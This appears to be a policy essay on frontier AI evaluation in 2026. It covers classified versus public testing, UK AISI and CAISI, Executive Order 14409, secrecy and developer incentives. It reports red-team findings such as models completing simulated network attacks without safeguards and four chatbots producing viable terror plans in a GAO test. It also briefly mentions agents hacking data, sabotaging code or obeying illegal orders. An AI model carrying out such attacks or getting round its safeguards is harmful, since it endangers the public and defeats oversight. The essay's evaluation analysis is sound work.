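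Britain's institute has kept much of its earlier work under its new name. In 2024 it tested for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour, weak safeguards, and effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs. Since the name change, it has continued to publish studies of persuasion and model behaviour. In February 2026 it also announced the first 60 grants from a £27 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make models act as their developers intend.

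Third-party evaluators therefore can't tell from the word "security" in an institute's name which work is left for them. A study of how chatbots influence people might duplicate government work in Britain but fill a gap in the United States.

### How much testing needs a clearance

Private researchers have studied some of the same dangers without classified information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

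The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to handle small volumes of liquid, keep cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models, but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

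The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did better in four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

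So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

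The trial isn't a worst-case estimate either. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Many participants also used the models poorly. Of those who had them, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined group would have better tools and more practice. But the participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one continuous project.

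A clearance would have helped only with part of this. Cleared experts might have known whether these five tasks are the ones that stop real attackers. But getting a precise estimate, rather than one based on nine successes, takes more participants, more time and better pilot studies, which any well-funded research group could arrange. The researchers had already obtained models without their safety classifiers. For security advice, they consulted a board that included national security experts, who assessed the risks of publishing and approved publication.

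Written tests are cheaper and give very different results. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The organisation's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has questions on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model got 61% of the human-pathogen questions exactly right, the highest score among 13 models. SecureBio compares models against a score of 31%, which is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. The developer was reporting on its own model, but the result shows that a private organisation can write a demanding test about potential weapons agents and that a company can publish the score.

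Models beat experts on written tests, but novices who used models finished hardly any more laboratory work than those who didn't, and these results are hard to reconcile. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, and that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Finding out which explanation is right may be the most useful next step in judging the biological risk, and it doesn't require classified information.

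Government cyber testing is also more open than one might expect. UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

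The institute kept publishing as models improved. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 out of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 out of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added models that anyone can download. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so a small non-profit could afford the runs, though perhaps not the experts who build the network.

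These results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended targets, because it starts with access to the network, no one responds to its attacks, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. UK AISI is developing networks with active defences. It could use ordinary commercial security software for many of these, but a faithful copy of a power company's network, or a defence based on intelligence about recent attacks, would probably have to stay secret.

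On this evidence, AI evaluations need classified testing much more for nuclear weapons than for biology or cyber. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for clearances, which seems right for most biological work. But the public evidence is biased because it rarely includes classified work. Uncleared researchers can do a great deal, as the open studies show, but we can't tell from those studies how much they are missing.

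### The case for government specialists

The secrecy argument for government evaluation is strongest where information about the threat is classified. The UK AI Security Institute says that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use such information to assess national security risks. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may lack both the data and the expertise to test their own models in classified areas.

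Governments also have to act on what they learn. UK AISI tracks progress in cyberattacks partly to help the government prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on defending themselves. A minister deciding whether to warn hospitals about a new kind of attack is better off hearing from staff who ran the test than reading a company's summary of it.

Ball thinks assessing biological risks and large-scale cyberattacks is obviously a job for government because governments exist to protect people from physical harm. His case for the American institute therefore doesn't depend on secrecy. He was comfortable with the institute partly because it had no regulatory powers. He also imagined private organisations writing tests for everyday uses, such as software that updates hospital records, while the institute supplied open tools and guidance.

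Ball thinks government should be able to assess catastrophic misuse whether or not the information is classified, which would make the novice biology trial part of its job. The proposed split, based on clearances, would leave that trial to third parties. The two views agree on nuclear weapons but disagree on most of biology, where a government might want its own results even though others could produce them.

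### What a clearance can't do

The first constraint is a shortage of qualified people. The Frontier Model Forum says the field particularly needs professionals with both deep technical knowledge of AI and expertise in subjects such as biosecurity, a combination it calls rare. Requiring a clearance as well can only make the group smaller. TRAINS eases the shortage by letting specialists from different agencies work together, but an AI specialist who helps a weapons laboratory test a model will still need permission to see the laboratory's classified information.

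Even with clearances, institutes depend on developers for access to most models. CAISI's agreements describe voluntary improvements to products, and UK AISI calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". A developer that objects to a test can withhold a version of the model without safeguards or allow too little time for testing. Models that anyone can download are the exception, so UK AISI could test GLM-5.2 without using its developer's service.

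The hardest problem is telling the company what a test found. Suppose a cleared tester discovers that a model has given a correct, classified detail about a weapon. To fix the model, an engineer at the company needs to know which answer was dangerous. But the engineer may not have a clearance, and pointing to the answer would confirm that it is correct. If the tester says only that the model reveals too much about nuclear weapons, the company may make it refuse questions on whole subjects, including ordinary coursework in nuclear engineering.

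In 2024 the UK institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security. Giving clearances to a few of a developer's engineers would help, although they couldn't freely explain the fix to their colleagues. NNSA's list of indicators is another option, because it describes what a suspicious conversation looks like without revealing how a weapon works. That suits a filter, which only has to recognise a subject. The list would be less useful for checking whether a company had removed one dangerous fact from a model, since the tester would have to ask about that fact and know the right answer.

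## What happened when US testing moved into a classified process

Until June 2026 the main US evaluator of frontier models was CAISI, a civilian office that published some of its findings. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the most important decision about it. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews.

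### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns protecting government computers and critical infrastructure from attack. Section 3, on frontier models, gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process. They were the Treasury Secretary, the NSA director (acting for the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security).

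Their main job was to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number or description for the threshold.

The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House's head of cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. The phrase is ambiguous, but it most naturally refers to setting the threshold. The order doesn't name anyone to decide whether a particular model has reached it, though most readers assume the NSA director makes that decision too.

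The three officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

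The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may happen well before its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, government access could start at the beginning of September.

Section 3 can't be used to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing AI models, so a developer can stay out of the framework and still release its model. But the government has other ways to block or delay a release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel entirely free to refuse to take part in the framework.

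The order doesn't mention CAISI. Its closest reference is a requirement to consult the Commerce Secretary on section 3 as a whole, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Commerce isn't among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold. CAISI could still take part, since the three officials can coordinate with other agencies as they see fit.

The order also does not require CAISI to stop testing or publishing. The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives no obvious reason to withhold a review of, for example, a model's knowledge of chemistry.

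### How CAISI's reports stopped

The Journal's report of 9 June relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary of it in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Trump administration officials directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models before release and how much of that work the public should see.

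CAISI had already had setbacks that year. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why.

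One of the first public objections to the halt came from Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator from the president's own Republican Party. On 30 June he wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science policy director, Michael Kratsios. His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and supported its role, and he asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mostly from competition with China, saying that open findings help American researchers and benchmark developers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

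Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns as CAISI's director, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

Despite the halt, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete working attack from a known software vulnerability. The administration may have been more willing to publish about a Chinese model than an American one, or it may have made an exception because the British were involved. Neither government seems to have explained the exception.

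The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies were facing a lawsuit. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes complaints, including from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, that the agencies had revealed very little about how they test frontier models.

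In the autumn, after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("CAISI" here refers to it under both names.) Since then, it has put its name to at least two public projects. One is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with Scale AI, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The other is a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. CAISI invited public comment on the draft on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

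CAISI still publishes work on how to test models, so the claim in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that it "has stopped publishing its research" is a little too broad. The reported halt applied to its regular reviews of particular models, which don't appear to have resumed by early December. The pause reportedly happened because the government was still implementing the order, but the framework had been ready since August.

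### Who leads the testing now

The NSA has the strongest claim to lead cyber testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary programme. The NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. Without that list, the public can't tell whether a newly released model passed the government's test, failed it or never took it.

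Two sources familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it continues to test frontier models. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

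Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think moving closer to the president would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

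On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three other leaders: Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The announcement concerned American leadership in AI and relations with companies and the public, so it's unclear whether the force has any authority over testing.

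Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael shows that the administration treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He fears this will overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence weakens this concern slightly, because consumer protection is a large part of his agency's job. But the benchmark in the order tests only cyber capabilities, so Toh is right that it won't reveal much about harms in those areas.

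The officials the NSA director must consult have also changed. Kirsten Davies became acting National Cyber Director in November, replacing Cairncross, according to Republic World's *White House Appoints Kirsten Davies as Acting Cyber Chief*. Cairncross was one of the two officials Budd wrote to. Both the National Cyber Director's office and CAISI now have temporary heads.

### What readers could check in CAISI's DeepSeek review

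CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, shows what the public gets from an open review. CAISI tested the model in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

DeepSeek's technical report had presented the model as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which came out eight months before DeepSeek's model. A business choosing a model could compare the two accounts and ask why they differed.

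Readers could also see which fields produced the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. The overall lag therefore depends on how much weight each field gets. Suppose a model is 2 months behind in mathematics and 10 months behind in each of four other fields. Its average lag is 8.4 months if all five fields count equally, but 6 months if mathematics counts for half.

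CAISI also claimed that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder compared this claim with an index from Artificial Analysis, a private company that ranks models, and found that the gap there had stayed roughly constant. The gap could be eight months today under either trend, but CAISI and Artificial Analysis disagree about whether it is growing. Readers could notice this disagreement only because both had published their results.

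The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. That is plausible, because the US government wants American companies to win, and it's a good reason to want the details. But the review didn't entirely favour the American side, since it found that DeepSeek's model cost less to use than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests.

Anyone with enough computing power could also download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run similar tests. Outsiders can't do this with an unreleased American model, for which a government report may be one of the few outside sources of evidence.

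The public's loss is easy to overstate, however, because CAISI wasn't a major public source on GPT-5.6, Mythos or Fable. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of these models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported problems privately. The clearest loss is official American assessments of foreign models, although the Kimi K3 report is an exception. The bigger loss may come later, if the government learns something important about a covered model and nobody outside can find out.

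### What secrecy protects and what it costs

One good reason to keep a cyber benchmark secret is that a test loses its value once models have learned from its questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI raises this problem about DualChem.

Attack methods are a more serious concern. The NSA knows a lot about breaking into computers, and a realistic benchmark might use techniques that still work. Publishing the tasks would reveal those techniques to criminals and foreign governments.

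Even a score alone could help an adversary. If a test copies the control system of a particular kind of power station, an attacker can infer from a high score that the model can probably break into the real system. A foreign intelligence service may also learn from the score which model is worth stealing, a risk that Budd mentions in his letter.

These arguments are strong for tasks and methods but weaker for results. DualChem's 600 questions are private, but Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on them and released summary results. The models got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They also answered most questions even when they recognised that the information could be misused. Policymakers can use these results, which would be very little help to someone trying to poison people.

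The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, withheld more. In spring 2026 its staff secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by asking for help with a bombing or an attack that would damage the economy. All four produced plans in less than 12 hours, and outside experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the attack on the electrical grid would have an effect. The GAO published these findings but left out its prompts, the recipes, and which model produced which plan, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

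The GAO's approach prevents readers from repeating the tests or learning which company's safeguards were worst, though a comparison based on one test per model would have been unreliable anyway. Congress still learned that users could get around the safeguards on all four products, and it didn't need to know the methods to act on that finding.

Britain has continued to publish results on American models' cyber skills. On 1 December UK AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated attack, in which a model must break into the network of a fictional research company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute spent five months building the test and that GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours. The test had no human defenders, and the models ran without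 the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.

Anyone in Russia or China can read that announcement, so the US gains less by keeping a similar result of its own secret. The NSA's benchmark may well be different. If it is based on real targets, publishing it would expose their weaknesses, which is not a risk with a fictional company.

The main problem with secrecy is that flaws in the tests are harder to find. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, described a common one to the Associated Press. If a test checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight, the agent can pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. Outside researchers might notice this flaw if they can see the scoring method and the agent's steps, but if the test is classified, only the few people with access to it can catch the problem.

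Third-party evaluators also lose a way to check their work. An evaluator with a new hacking test could run it on models CAISI had already reviewed and see whether the two rankings agreed. If they didn't, one of the tests might be broken, or the new one might measure a skill CAISI had missed. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some evaluators may still get results. But no published rule sets out who qualifies or what they may do with the results.

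For most of CAISI's reviews, a complete halt to publication is hard to justify on security grounds, because the government could remove dangerous details and publish the rest, as the GAO did. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the NSA's own benchmark, where even the choice of tasks might reveal what the agency knows. That benchmark still needs a way to catch mistakes without publishing anything.

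### Letting research centres check the NSA's work

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process could catch an error.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60, but the scoring software rejects correct solutions to 20 of the tasks. A model that can do 70 of the tasks, including 14 of the faulty ones, would score only 56 and fall below the threshold. The NSA might take the low score as a sign that the model is fairly safe, while an independent assessor who tried known solutions on every task would find the fault.

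Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, often run by universities or non-profits, do research for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity before, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product before officials approve it.

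The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The order includes no such criteria, although early access to a powerful model gives a bank or utility an advantage over those without it.

The research centres don't fit neatly into the proposed split between government institutes and third-party evaluators. They aren't government agencies, but many of their staff can do classified work. If they can assess a secret benchmark, then testing that requires clearances doesn't necessarily require government employees.

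The centres don't depend on the developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help the centres start quickly, but may also make them reluctant to tell an important client that its benchmark is wrong. Their findings would probably be classified too, so the public and uncleared evaluators would learn little more than they do now.

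Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. These shorten the preparation more than the assessment itself. If a centre needed the one to two weeks that UK AISI allowed for its lightest tests in 2024, it would use 23% to 47% of the 30-day window for each model. The centre could save time by working alongside the NSA, or the developer could delay release, though a company in a close race might prefer to leave a voluntary programme rather than wait.

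The centre could do less work by checking the benchmark once, and again whenever the NSA changed it. This would catch the faulty tasks in the example above without delaying individual releases. It wouldn't catch a mistake in testing one model, such as giving it the wrong tools or too little time, so the centre might still need to repeat a sample of the NSA's tests.

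## Why developers have weak incentives to study some risks

Under the proposed split, the government would do the work that requires clearances. The case for giving other work to third-party evaluators depends on the claim that developers study some risks too little. The usual argument for this claim comes from economics. A company pays for harm to itself, but it doesn't automatically pay for harm to other people, which economists call an externality. It therefore has too little reason to prevent such harm, or even to find out how likely it is.

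### What a study is worth to a developer and to society

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million studying a risk, and that this would let it find and fix some problems, cutting the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%. An accident would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $10 billion. With these invented figures, the study would reduce everyone else's expected losses by $50 million but the developer's by only $500,000, far less than the developer would spend on it.

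The study is worth $0.5 million to the developer (0.5% of $100 million) and $50.5 million to society as a whole (0.5% of $10.1 billion). If the developer paid for the study, it would be $19.5 million worse off and society as a whole would be $30.5 million better off, so a developer that cared only about profit wouldn't run it.

Lawsuits can narrow this gap. The study would pay for itself if the developer expected to bear at least $4 billion of the loss, because 0.5% of $4 billion is $20 million. To reach that threshold, courts would have to make the developer cover an average of 39% of other people's losses.

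Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives reasons to doubt that developers would run the study. He compares liability with safety regulation on four points: whether companies or public authorities know more about the danger, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. If there is only a 30% chance that victims sue and win, the developer expects an accident to cost it $3.1 billion, and the study is worth $15.5 million to it, which is less than the study costs. A developer with only $3 billion to lose wouldn't run the study either, even if victims were certain to win, because the study could save it at most 0.5% of $3 billion, or $15 million.

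In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount. Liability fails because companies may escape paying for harm, and regulation fails because the regulator doesn't know enough about the risk. With frontier AI, regulators know too little partly because the studies don't exist. Public money for outside studies would help.

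But moving the study to a third party solves only part of the problem, because the developer still has to fix any flaw the third party finds. If the fix costs more than the $0.5 million it would save the developer, the developer has the same reason to do nothing as before, unless publicity or a regulator changes its incentives.

### Delay, liability, rivals and slow harms

A study can also hurt the developer that runs it. Suppose the $20 million study has a 10% chance of finding a problem that delays a release and costs the developer $200 million in sales. The study's expected cost to the developer then doubles to $40 million. Some of those sales would go to rivals, so society would lose less from the delay than the developer would.

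Research findings can also create legal trouble for a developer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company demonstrably knew its product might be unsafe. Staying ignorant gives a company no protection under strict liability, where it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, and its own research may be the best evidence against it. Courts can also consider what a company should have known, but that is hard to establish for a new kind of harm with no agreed test.

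Developers also have less incentive to fund research when much of the benefit goes to other companies. If a new test method cost $20 million to develop and saved each of six developers $6 million, they would save $36 million together, but none would pay for it alone. They could split the cost through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. However, companies have some reason to keep results to themselves, because safety research sometimes also makes models more capable, and Delaney and colleagues note that publishing it may help competitors.

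Finally, some harms take years to appear, or show up only when many companies' products are in use. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested what a model could produce. Few studied how using models affects people, or how widespread use affects society. The counts are now out of date, but the explanation still holds. Some effects appear only after repeated use, and others are too small to detect in one person but matter across a population. A developer that tests a model for a few weeks before release can't observe either kind of effect, and it doesn't have its rivals' data.

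### Which risks fit the argument

Developers have weak incentives to study long-term effects on users, such as dependence on a chatbot, mainly because these effects take a long time to appear. The people harmed are customers, who can leave if they are unhappy, so the developer loses more than it would from harm to strangers, though it may also earn more from heavy use. Some of these harms do lead to lawsuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes suits against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over claims that its bots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A mild effect on millions of people would be much harder to sue over, because no single user could easily prove it.

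When many AI agents interact and cause harm, it is hard to work out who is to blame. Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs' reactions to each other helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market. If five developers' agents caused the $10 billion accident together and a court divided the damages equally, each developer would pay the victims $2 billion. The study would then be worth $10.5 million to each developer, about half its cost. Testing the agents together would also require rivals to cooperate, which may raise competition-law concerns. However, customers want agents that work well with other agents, so developers have a commercial reason to study at least the failures that customers notice.

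Developers also use their models internally, often before anyone outside has seen them. Testing these models carefully could mean delaying a tool that the company's researchers want to use, and no customer would reward the company for the delay. The developer does have some incentive to test, since a model that sabotages code or leaks secrets harms its own company first. But outsiders can suffer too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches in which AI agents hacked into government data and swarmed into external repositories, which an agent could also do before its public release.

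Concentration of power is the risk that a few companies or officials use AI to gain far more economic or political control than they have now. In theory, this risk fits the externality argument best, because the developer might gain from the outcome that harms everyone else. In the worked example, the developer would then make a profit instead of losing $100 million, and a study that made the outcome less likely would have negative value to it. The harm would also develop over years and across many organisations, and it is less clear that testing models is the right way to study it. An evaluator could check whether a model obeys an illegal order that a human official might refuse, but not whether one company has too much influence over a government.

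Environmental costs are a classic externality, but developers' failure to disclose them may be a bigger problem than failure to study them. A developer that runs its own data centres pays for the electricity, so it presumably knows how much it uses. One that rents computing power may know less about its emissions, since these depend on where the data centres are and some providers won't reveal that.

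Harms to workers include poor conditions for the people who label training data and screen disturbing content, and job losses among people whose work AI replaces. Developers could investigate the working conditions now, but they have little to gain from publishing bad news about them. Job losses depend on what thousands of employers do, so no developer can measure them from its own records.

### What developers evaluate and report

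*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on reporting. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The paper scores each one on seven subjects: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

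These are the average scores for four large developers:

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
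| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it covered bias in some depth. Developers' reports cover a whole model, and they scored zero on every subject they left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

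Developers report most about sensitive content, which can embarrass them quickly, while only about 8% of their reports mention data and moderation labour. Environmental reporting has worsened, from an average of 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. The mix of companies changed over that period, but Reuel and colleagues also found that detail declined over time when they compared successive models from the same developer.

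Ten people from organisations that develop models gave interviews, and some were frank about why certain risks get little evaluation or reporting. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that the environment had become a "touchy subject", so companies reported nothing. A third said that most social impacts lack good evaluation methods, which is a problem even for developers who want to study them.

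Research papers show a similar pattern. Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered a group of high-stakes subjects that included persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and legal liabilities such as copyright. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release.

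However, the universities' figure was only 6%. Academics don't have a product to protect, so commercial incentives can't explain why they wrote so little about these subjects. They may lack the data, since companies hold the records of how people use their models. The classification is also rough, because it relied on an OpenAI model to sort the papers and on keywords in titles and abstracts to find the high-stakes subjects.

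Reuel and colleagues' scores also suggest that removing the profit motive isn't enough to produce good reporting. In reports published with a new model, non-profit developers averaged 0.56, the same as companies, and government developers averaged 0.36. One possible reason, suggested by an interviewee, is that non-profits have less money for evaluations.

In their public safety frameworks, developers say which catastrophic risks they track and what they will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine of the twelve companies tracked only two to four kinds of risk, usually from among cyberattacks, weapons of mass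 destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The companies scored lowest on commitments to identify unknown risks. Nine scored 0%, and the other three scored at most 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team to look for such risks, with a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories, so the commitment is feasible.

A low score means a company's commitments are weak, but the company may do more in practice. California's law gives large developers a reason to be cautious about what they promise, since it allows fines of up to $1 million each time one violates its own framework. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, which produced the scores, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

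### Why developers study biological and cyber risks

Biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the risks developers test for most, and developers also put a great deal of work into alignment. This contradicts the simple externality argument. Most of the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack would fall on people outside the company, so if the argument were right, developers would neglect that risk more than almost any other.

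Reputation explains some of this. If investigators traced an attack to one company's model, the company might lose its customers or face a shutdown order. If that would cost the developer $50 billion instead of $100 million, the $20 million study would be worth $250 million to it. This incentive is much weaker for a harm that is gradual or that nobody can trace to one product.

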